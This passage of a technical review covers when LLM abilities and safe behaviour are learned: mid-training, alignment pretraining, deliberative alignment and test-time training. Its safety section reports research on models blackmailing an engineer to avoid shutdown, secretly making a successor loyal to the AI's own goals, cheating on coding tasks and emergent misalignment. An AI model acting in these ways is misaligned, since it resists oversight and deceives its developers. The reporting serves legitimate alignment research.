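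When reinforcement learning started from the base model, it moved the weights about as far as it did after mid-training, but achieved much less. So the size of a weight change doesn't reliably predict its effect. The two mid-training mixtures also moved Granite's weights almost equally far, but in clearly different directions (a cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same direction), and only one produced the large gain in science.

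How far a model's weights move depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps, so the weight measurements can't establish that mid-training builds abilities and reinforcement learning only refines them. During reinforcement learning, Llama's score rose by more than 20 points despite a tiny change in its weights, and Granite learned to solve some programming problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts beforehand. Sixteen failures don't prove that a problem was out of reach, but they make refinement alone a less complete explanation.

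### Frontier models

The largest model in these studies has 32 billion parameters, and most of the problems need a single written answer. Frontier models also train on tasks with hundreds of steps, where they can run a program and try something else if it fails. The results give the model new information, so it is less limited by its own first guesses. Yue and colleagues suggest that this kind of interaction, along with much more training, could overcome the limits they found.

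The amount of reinforcement learning also differs. Yue and colleagues' own run lasted 450 steps and PRISM's runs lasted about 1,000, while Microsoft AI reports steady gains over thousands of steps. If a model's range narrows early and widens later, short experiments will mostly show the narrowing.

Outsiders can't repeat the pass@k comparison on the leading closed models because the companies don't release the base versions. Even if they could, a base model's success on a problem wouldn't show that pre-training alone was enough, because a modern base model has usually been trained on many worked solutions in mid-training.

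The 1% exposure figure and the best budget splits are the results least likely to carry over to other models, because they come from 100-million-parameter models trained only on arithmetic stories. The need for occasional success applies to models of any size, but a stronger base model already succeeds at more problems and may need less preparation. Nemotron-H had the best math scores of PRISM's 8-billion-parameter base models and was the one that made progress on AIME without mid-training.

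## Where values and safe behaviour are taught

Mid-training on worked solutions can prepare a model for reinforcement learning in mathematics. In 2026, several groups tested whether a similar step can prepare a model to behave well.

Developers usually leave values and safe behaviour to post-training. The base model learns from whatever its text contains, and fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning then teach it to refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and keep a steady character. The weakness is that the post-training examples cover only some of the situations a model will meet.

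*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had this problem with its Claude 4 models. Nearly all the safety training for those models was ordinary chat, without tools. In one test, a model acted as the email agent of a fictional company and discovered that it would soon be shut down. It sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent the shutdown. The researchers think the model read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in such stories. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

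The researchers tried the obvious remedy, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI faced similar dilemmas and always resisted the temptation. This reduced the average rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what the developers intend) only from 22% to 15%.

### Model spec midtraining

A model can draw different lessons from the same example. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to fix in advance which lesson the model will draw. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave (Anthropic calls its own a constitution). The researchers continue next-token training of a base model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tune the model on example conversations.

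Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) adapts this method to Gemini 3 Flash and describes how to make the documents. The researchers split a description of the desired character into separate traits. For each document, they had a language model plan which trait to show, what Gemini would do because of it, and how the text would make that reason clear. The model then wrote a Reddit thread, blog post, email or research paper from a world in which Gemini already behaves this way. The researchers then had each draft criticized and, ideally, rewritten from scratch.

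The researchers also searched the whole collection for patterns that no single document would reveal. In many early documents, a character resented something Gemini did and then had an epiphany about it. Their chat data had a similar problem. It included many examples of asking the user to clarify a vague request, and although each example was sensible, the model learned to ask for clarification even when the user asked "What is 1+1?"

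In their clearest experiment, Li and colleagues wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec appealed to affordability and the other to American culture. They mid-trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The model trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on the American culture spec took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the difference must come from the mid-training documents.

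A second experiment used the email-agent test. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Mid-training followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations lowered the misalignment rate of Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 5%, and of Qwen3-32B from 54% to 7%. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the mid-training documents, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%.

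Part of this advantage is that the model needs less fine-tuning data. When Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning set to up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3's score came close to zero without the documents, as long as the examples included reasoning. The spec also covered self-preservation, which is what the test measures, so the result shows that training on documents and chat carries over to an agent's actions more than it shows that the training carries over to unforeseen problems.

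Google DeepMind's results were more mixed. Fine-tuning on synthetic chat improved the model's scores on all four alignment tests, which included long conversations with a hostile user. Mid-training improved most of the scores and often added to the gain from fine-tuning. But the researchers went many weeks without a positive result, and often found that mid-training had badly damaged the model's other abilities. Their early mid-trained models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

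### Changing what the training text says about AI

A developer can also change what a model reads about AI systems in general. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face a high-stakes choice and behave well. For others, they added documents in which AIs behave badly. For another model, they removed most discussion of AI by replacing about 9% of the web text.

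Each test question offers the models two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's data. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, with no system prompt after post-training.

| Change to the training text | Base model | After post-training |
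|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good behaviour, mid-training only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good behaviour, in a final 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad behaviour, mid-training only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad behaviour, in a final 1 billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |

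A model given documents about good behaviour throughout training led the unchanged model by about 36 points, and 22 points of that lead remained after post-training. When the documents were added only in mid-training, the lead fell from 39 points to 11. Adding them late therefore had the largest immediate effect, but more of it was lost. The model given the documents throughout was also trained on about 11 times as many of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

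The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training ended up better than the unchanged model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But the same documents did harm when they were introduced late, and nobody has explained the difference.

The measure is narrow, because choosing between two written options is far easier than behaving well through a long task. Tice and colleagues also generated thousands of documents around each of the main questions, so the model had read about very similar choices. On textbook questions with no matching documents, the base model's rate still fell from 40% to 6%, which is better evidence. Fictional stories about virtuous AIs in ordinary situations worked much less well.

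OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests that last point. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then put it through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. On the original two-option questions, the results still came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In most chat tests, whether the documents had shown good or bad behaviour made little difference. In agent tests, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems, neither set of documents made a significant difference on average. Both sets improved some chat scores, perhaps because training on any text about AI misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent in the model.

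The best time to add safety data during pre-training also depends on how the model is later trained and used. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger, added refusals and tagged unsafe text, starting at the beginning of training or after 20% or 60% of it. With ordinary text generation, the models that started late complied with fewer harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on school math, starting at 20% worked best. Starting at the beginning worked best when the software used the tags to discard risky continuations. A model that saw only safe text was the least safe base model under ordinary generation, which suggests that a model needs some knowledge of harmful material to avoid it.

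Order may matter less within mid-training. *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment* reports that arranging constitutional documents into a curriculum had little or no lasting effect, and that including the documents mattered more than how they were structured.

### Teaching rules and reasons in post-training

Post-training can teach a model rules directly as well as through examples. In RLHF, people or models may use written rules to judge answers, but the model in training is trained only on the judgments and has to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models.

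The developers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, with no safety data. They put the relevant safety rules into its instructions, give it a prompt, and record its reasoning and answer. After a reward model filters the results, they delete the rules from the instructions and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples. These examples quote and apply rules that no longer appear in the instructions, so the model must learn to recall them. The developers then train it with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the rules. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests.

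Safety training can leave some of a model's older behaviour in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used this method to train small models on reasoning from larger ones. When a model gave an unsafe answer, it often answered the same prompt safely in most of eight attempts. Its internal state after an unsafe answer was also closer to that of the original model. Choosing the attempt least like the original model cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28 to 35% on three tests, and a similar method still helped after reinforcement learning. The original models had already had ordinary post-training, so the leftover behaviour doesn't necessarily come from pre-training.

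Anthropic's 2026 experiments suggest that training a model on reasons as well as correct actions works better than training it on correct actions alone. When Kutasov and colleagues replaced their 10,000 transcripts with ones in which the AI explained its ethical reasoning, the misalignment rate fell from 15% to about 3%. They then tried conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. A model trained on three million tokens of these conversations did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and it did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a lot, as the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

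Li and colleagues tested the same idea in mid-training by expanding a five-rule spec in two ways. One version explained the values behind each rule, and the other added more detailed rules. The two versions were equally long. Both reduced misalignment, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the original rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and zero, so the choice between extra rules and explanations mattered less.

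Kutasov and colleagues also combined the two phases, training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on ordinary chat data. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Either of two differences could explain why this seems to contradict OpenAI's result. Anthropic's reinforcement learning included tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's left safety out to isolate the effect of the documents. Anthropic's documents also described the model's own character in detail, while OpenAI's described fictional AIs.

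Reinforcement learning may also be able to teach good character without special documents. OpenAI reports that mixing a small share of tasks that reward beneficial traits into a mostly standard training mixture improved alignment well beyond those tasks.

### How later training can override it

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions under which the documents stop working. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They mid-trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

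When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, consistent with the cheese experiment. But when 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheaper crew against the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked, the model still described the charter correctly and endorsed it, so a chat test would have missed the change.

This result is less surprising than the ratio of tokens suggests. Choosing the cheapest crew explained every example, but following the charter explained only the 98% in which the two motives didn't conflict. Still, real post-training data probably contains such conflicts too, and an imperfect reward function that rewards cheating would supply many more than 164.

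Mid-training also helped less than its supporters hope with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with mid-training on the charter and 19% without it. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of the two clauses from the mid-training documents and left only descriptions. In another Gemma model, replacing SFT with reinforcement learning without written reasoning cut the advantage of mid-training from 34% to 8%. Most of these figures come from a single run in an artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues note that frontier developers may have better methods.

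Fine-tuning a model on narrow data can also make it misaligned more generally, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same code appeared as material for a security course, so the models had apparently learned something about intent as well as code. Other narrow data has the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

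Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, and none of the changes to the pre-training data gave consistent protection. But the alignment gains held when the researchers trained the models on 728 million tokens of harmless Python and multiple-choice data. The content of the later data therefore seems to matter more than the amount.

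Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers evidence that fine-tuning draws on a character the model already contains. The researchers found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

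If this explanation is right, good documents can make a good character the default without removing the bad ones. Deleting text about AI wouldn't remove them either, since the model Tice and colleagues trained without such text was just as vulnerable. A model can also learn about malice from stories and arguments between people.

### Comparisons that would settle the question

No published experiment has yet shown which phase is best for this training. A direct test would train separate models on the same number of tokens from the same documents, added throughout pre-training, only in mid-training, or after post-training. Every model would need the same full post-training, run once with safety tasks in the reinforcement learning and once without, because the Anthropic and OpenAI experiments differ most on this point.

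Mid-training also needs to be tested against a stronger alternative. Li and colleagues compared it with the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment but not with the reinforcement learning that normally follows. A fairer comparison would use the same amount of compute and equally careful writing for constitutional documents, conversations that explain ethical reasoning, and the complete deliberative method. It should also include control models trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, to show whether the effect depends on what the documents teach or only on their being about AI.

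The tests should include long agent tasks and principles that no example demonstrates. Researchers should measure durability separately by fine-tuning each finished model on harmless data, on data with a gradually rising share of conflicting examples, and on the narrow data that causes emergent misalignment. If early training makes values more durable, it should take more conflicting examples to change the behaviour of models that received it. Each condition would need several runs, since most of the current evidence on timing and conflict comes from single runs.

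## Test-time training on a single task

All the training described so far ends before anyone uses the model. Test-time training starts after an input arrives.

The program first builds a small temporary training set D(x) from the input x. Starting from the model's usual weights θ₀, it takes some gradient steps to reduce the loss on that set:

$$\theta_x \approx \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{d\in D(x)} \mathcal{L}(d;\theta)$$

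The model answers x with the adapted weights θₓ. The program then either restores θ₀ or keeps the changes for the next input. Some newer models build such updates into their layers, as fast weights. Building the training set is usually the hard part, because the input comes without its answer.

Neither adding examples to the prompt nor reasoning for longer changes a model's weights. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training improves on prompting alone, using BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language tasks such as ordering adjectives and matching brackets. With ten solved examples of each task in the prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 50.5%. When it also trained on those ten examples first, it averaged 57.8%. The model answered without written reasoning in both cases, so the comparison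 doesn't show whether longer reasoning would have helped as much.

### Learning from an unlabelled picture

Sun and colleagues gave their image classifier shared lower layers and two branches, one to name the object and one to predict how far the image had been rotated. They first trained both branches on labelled images. At test time, training on the rotation task updated the shared layers, which also changed the features that the naming branch received.

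The table shows percentage error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with each type of damage applied at its most severe level.

| Method | Undamaged | Noise | Pixelation | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 8.9 | 50.5 | 55.8 | 28.1 |
| Trained on both tasks, then fixed | 8.1 | 49.4 | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| Test-time training, reset after each picture | 7.9 | 45.6 | 47.2 | 25.1 |
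| Test-time training, changes carried forward | 8.2 | 25.8 | 18.1 | 16.9 |

Training on a single picture helped only a little. Most of the gain came from keeping the changes from one picture to the next, over thousands of pictures with the same kind of damage. In practice, that would require inputs that stay similar for a while.

The method works when a step that improves rotation prediction also improves classification. Sun and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of smooth loss functions, a small step helps whenever the gradients of the two tasks agree closely enough. The alignment term in Liu and colleagues' bound on forgetting makes the same comparison. In Sun and colleagues' actual network, gradient agreement correlated with improvement at 0.93 across 75 test sets. But a user can't check this condition for a new picture, because computing the classification gradient requires the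 true label.

Rotation didn't help with some pictures, such as those of airplanes, partly because a plane in an empty sky may look equally natural at any angle, and partly because black margins on many of the pictures revealed the rotation. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaces rotation with the harder task of reconstructing a picture after 75% of it is hidden. Overfitting to that picture is acceptable because the adapted network doesn't have to classify any others.

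### Learning a puzzle from its examples

Language models often get a few solved examples with a task, and they can be trained on those examples. Akyürek and colleagues did this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

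Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs, A, B and C. The program makes three practice puzzles by leaving out each pair in turn. In one of them, the model sees A and B and has to predict the output of C. The program makes more practice puzzles by reordering the examples and by rotating, flipping or recolouring every grid. A rule such as "fill in the enclosed shapes" still holds after a rotation, so each copy gives the model another chance to learn it. The researchers trained the model on up to 250 practice puzzles for each original puzzle and went through them twice.

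They trained a separate low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each puzzle. For a weight matrix W in the original model, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training changes only A and B, while W stays fixed. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 128, which the researchers used for ARC, A has 128 rows and B has 128 columns, so together they contain about 1.05 million numbers, or 6% as many. The product BA has the same shape as W, but the changes it can express combine at most 128 independent directions. The constant α sets the strength of the change. B normally starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins. Because W stays fixed, removing the adapter restores the original model.

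After training, the model solved several rotated and flipped versions of the real puzzle, and the program reversed the transformation on each answer. The program kept the three most common answers for each transformation, then chose the two most common overall, since ARC allows two attempts.

On the 400 public validation puzzles, training and voting together raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 47.1%. The researchers had already fine-tuned this model on synthetic puzzles. Applying their method to another team's model gave 53.0%, and combining that with a system that writes programs gave about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. However, the combined system scored 47.5% on ARC's hidden test puzzles. The model may have seen some of the public puzzles in pre-training.

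The researchers tested the parts of their method on 80 puzzles with a 1-billion-parameter model. Without test-time training, the model solved about a sixth as many puzzles as it did with the full method.

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No loss on the examples shown in each practice puzzle | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Separate pairs instead of practice puzzles | 18 |
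| No rotated, flipped or recoloured copies | 13 |

The transformed copies mattered most, but few other tasks can be transformed so conveniently. BIG-Bench Hard had no such copies, which may be one reason the gain there was smaller. Sharing an adapter helped on BIG-Bench Hard, where some tasks involve related skills and the instructions distinguish the tasks.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has since beaten these ARC scores, with 82.8% on the same public puzzles. The 2024 result is still good evidence that a small model can learn a lot from a few examples, but it is no longer a reason to think that such puzzles require test-time training.

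### Making practice problems

Most requests don't come with solved examples. In *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own solved examples. They studied agents that must choose the right software tool for a request.

The program first checks how uncertain the model's choice of action is. It divides the probability of each available action by the total, then subtracts the second-highest result from the highest to get the margin. If three tools get 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, the margin is 0.06. If the margin is below a chosen threshold, the model generates a similar request with an answer. The program trains a LoRA adapter on that example, uses the adapted model to respond to the real request, and then restores the original weights. Otherwise, the model responds without this training.

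Training on one practice example per uncertain request raised accuracy by 4.3 to 6.1 points on four tests of tool use, with an average gain of 5.5. On one of the tests, the method beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning with 68 times fewer training examples. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that training on an example the model wrote itself brings out knowledge that it already has but doesn't use reliably. If the model lacks that knowledge, its practice answer may be wrong. When a stronger model wrote the examples instead, the gains were larger on complex tasks such as long conversations, perhaps because the weaker model's examples weren't good enough.

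### Using a majority vote as the reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which normally depends on knowing the right answer. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the model's most common answer instead. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 attempts at each problem and gave a reward of 1 to those whose answer matched the most common one and 0 to the rest. They then trained the model on 32 of the 64 attempts with GRPO, which compares attempts within a group.

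| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These gains came from training the model on a whole benchmark without its answers, including 80 passes through the AIME problems, and then testing it on the same problems. This is closer to studying a known exam without the answer key than to adapting to one new question. But training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others, so it had learned more than the answers to particular problems.

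The trained model could also do better than the original model's majority vote, even though that vote supplied its first rewards. As the model improves, its votes become more accurate and provide better rewards. Still, part of the improvement may have little to do with accurate rewards, since earlier researchers found that models can improve even when rewards are spurious.

Majority voting can also reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is 15, but in eight attempts the model answers 12 five times and 15 three times. The five wrong answers get a reward of 1, and the three right ones get 0. With GRPO's formula, each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29. Training therefore makes 12 more likely and 15 less likely, so in the next vote six or seven of the eight attempts may give 12. Once all eight do, every advantage is zero, and training on this problem stops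 with the model consistently wrong.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the case with only two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that one attempt is right, m the number of attempts (an odd number), and U the probability that the majority is wrong. For any positive γ,

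$$\rho\ge\tfrac12+\gamma\;\Rightarrow\;U\le e^{-2m\gamma^2},\qquad \rho\le\tfrac12-\gamma\;\Rightarrow\;U\ge 1-e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

If each attempt is right 60% of the time, a vote of five attempts is right 68% of the time and a vote of 65 about 95% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five is wrong 68% of the time and a vote of 65 about 95% of the time. More attempts make the result of the vote more predictable, whether or not it is correct.

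When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes. If 20% of attempts are right and no single wrong answexceeds 10%, a vote over many attempts will usually pick the right answer. This helps explain how TTRL could improve a model that was right only 13% of the time on AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999. On GPQA-Diamond, each question has four options, so wrong answers are split among only three, and the gains were small.

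Researchers have tried to make the vote safer. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts an answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and also learns from answers that are probably wrong. Wang and colleagues update the model more cautiously when the vote is close, and their method matched or beat the best earlier one in 24 of 30 comparisons. But neither method can detect an error that the model makes consistently. That requires an outside check, such as the one in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses tools to verify answers so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

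### Looking for one excellent solution

For some problems, such as making a program run faster, solutions can be scored reliably even though nobody knows the best one. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used a method called TTT-Discover, which applies reinforcement learning to one such problem at a time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, because people will use the finished model many times. Here the researchers needed only one excellent solution and could discard the adapted model afterwards. They therefore weighted each attempt a by

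$$w(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]}$$

where R is the reward and the denominator is the average over attempts from the same starting point. Suppose four attempts have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 2. With β = 2, the best attempt has a weight of 2.84 and each of the others has 0.39, so it receives 71% of the total. A larger β shifts even more weight to the best attempt, but can make early training unstable. The program adjusts β as it goes.

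The model also builds on its earlier solutions. The program favours starting points that have led to a high best score, but it also picks some it has rarely tried. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b made 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps, or 25,600 in total. One run cost about $500.

The table compares the results with earlier records and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training. The Erdős problem asks how to divide a list of whole numbers into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one set and a member of the other occurs too often. The researchers tried to lower the best known upper bound on a constant in that problem.

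| Problem | Best human result | Earlier AI record | Untrained attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| GPU program, microseconds on an H100 (lower is better) | 1,371 | None | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | None | 0.62 | 0.71 |

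The GPU result is the most impressive, since without test-time training the same model's program was about four times slower than the best human program. On the Erdős problem, simple repeated sampling beat the earlier AI record. On the cell data, an evolutionary search using the same model with fixed weights reached 0.70, so training added very little. A biologist who reviewed that result cautioned that a better benchmark score may not lead to better biological findings.

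The method didn't set a record on every task. It fell slightly short on a second mathematical inequality, matched the best known results for packing circles into a square, and did not beat the best human program on another GPU task.

Further tests on the first GPU problem show that training alone was not enough:

| Method | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Training for average reward, building on earlier solutions | 1,986 |
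| No training, building on earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Full training objective, starting from scratch each time | 5,274 |
| Neither training nor earlier solutions | 5,352 |

Training made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. When the model could build on earlier solutions, training for average reward helped only slightly, while training that favoured the best attempts cut the time by more than 40%. These results come from one problem, and the researchers note that better tuning might improve the other versions.

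The method currently requires a score that can improve gradually. The model can build on a program that is 5% faster, but not on a failed proof that is simply marked wrong.

### When it is worth the cost

Test-time training can help even when the input is familiar and the training examples aren't new. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the original model's limited capacity. A model that has to handle every kind of input makes compromises, and specializing temporarily lets it use more of its capacity for the concepts that matter to the current input.

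In their idealized model, an input involves a few of d₁ possible concepts, while the network has only d₂ dimensions in which to represent them all. They construct an example in which a single model trained on everything has an expected squared error of

$$1-\frac{d_2}{d_1}$$

With 10,000 concepts and 1,000 dimensions, the error is 0.9, where 1 is no better than always predicting zero. Training on k similar examples instead gives an error of at most the order of

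$$\frac{\sigma^2 s\log(d_1/s)}{k}$$

Here, s is roughly the number of concepts active in an input, and σ² measures the noise in the labels. The total number of concepts now appears only inside a logarithm. More examples reduce the error only if they involve the same few concepts, so the best neighbourhood is intermediate in size.

To test the idea, the researchers retrained an image classifier's last layer for each test picture, using similar examples from the original training data. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, this raised accuracy from 78.3% to 79.4%. When they ran ten of these specialized classifiers on all the test pictures, average accuracy was 77.0%, lower than the original classifier's. On handwritten digits, it fell from 98.6% to 36.4%. A change made for one input can therefore hurt accuracy on the next, which is a good reason to restore the original weights unless the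 inputs are closely related. If the changes are kept, the model also runs on different weights from those used in any earlier safety tests.

The researchers found a similar pattern in language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Before testing a model on a new text, they took one gradient step on each of 50 similar passages. This improved predictions at every size, but larger models gained less. The theory predicts this, since a larger model has to make fewer compromises. The largest models may therefore gain little on familiar material, though they could still benefit on problems that are new to them, as gpt-oss-120b did.

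Test-time training can also make a model worse at a task it already does well. On BIG-Bench Hard, it lowered accuracy on Boolean expressions from 85.7% to 80.4%. These problems require working through a chain of logical operations, and Akyürek and colleagues suggest that practice on examples helps more with recognizing a pattern than with calculating step by step.

Test-time training also makes answering slower. Sun and colleagues estimate that their method takes longer than ordinary classification by a factor of 2 × batch size × number of steps, which would be 640 for ten steps on batches of 32 altered copies of the picture. On ARC, training and answering took about seven minutes per puzzle on one A100 GPU. Skipping training on easy inputs can save much of this time. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, about 80% of the pictures had a low enough rotation loss to skip training with little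 effect on accuracy.

For an ordinary chatbot question, a better prompt or longer reasoning is usually cheaper to try first. Spending $500 on test-time training makes more sense for speeding up a GPU program, because the program can run millions of times after the adapted model is discarded.

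## Test-time training while reading a long input

In the ARC experiments, the model trained a temporary adapter for each puzzle before it answered. Test-time training can also happen while the model reads. The model updates some of its weights after every token or block of tokens, and these weights gradually store information that it would otherwise have to look up in the text.

### The growing cost of attention

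With full attention, the model caches a key and a value for every earlier token. The value is the information that token supplies. For each new token, the model combines all the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match the new token's query.

The cache keeps every detail, but the work per token grows with the length of the text. At 128,000 tokens, each new token needs 16 times as many comparisons as at 8,000. Reading the whole 128,000-token text takes about 256 times as many comparisons as reading an 8,000-token one.

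Sliding-window attention limits compute by comparing each token only with the few thousand before it. Recurrent networks such as Mamba 2 compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. Both methods keep the compute per token constant but lose information. Fast weights are also a fixed-size memory, and the model stores information in them by training them.

### Storing information in fast weights

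The simplest fast-weight memory is a single matrix W. For each token, the network's other weights, which stay fixed during use, produce a key k, a value v and a query q. The memory should return v when the model multiplies W by k, so a natural loss is ½‖Wk − v‖². One gradient step on this loss, followed by a reading of the memory, gives

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\eta\,(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=W_tq_t$$

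The term in brackets is the error in what the memory currently returns for this key, and o is the output the model reads using its query.

Suppose W starts at zero and the step size η is 1. Storing the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) gives

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the key now returns (3, 1) exactly. Next, the model stores (0, 2) under the key (0.6, 0.8). For this key, W₁ returns (1.8, 0.6), so the error is (−1.8, 1.4), and the update gives

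$$W_2=W_1+\begin{pmatrix}-1.8\\1.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.92&-1.44\\1.84&1.12\end{pmatrix}$$

The second key returns (0, 2) exactly, but the first now returns (1.92, 1.84) instead of (3, 1).

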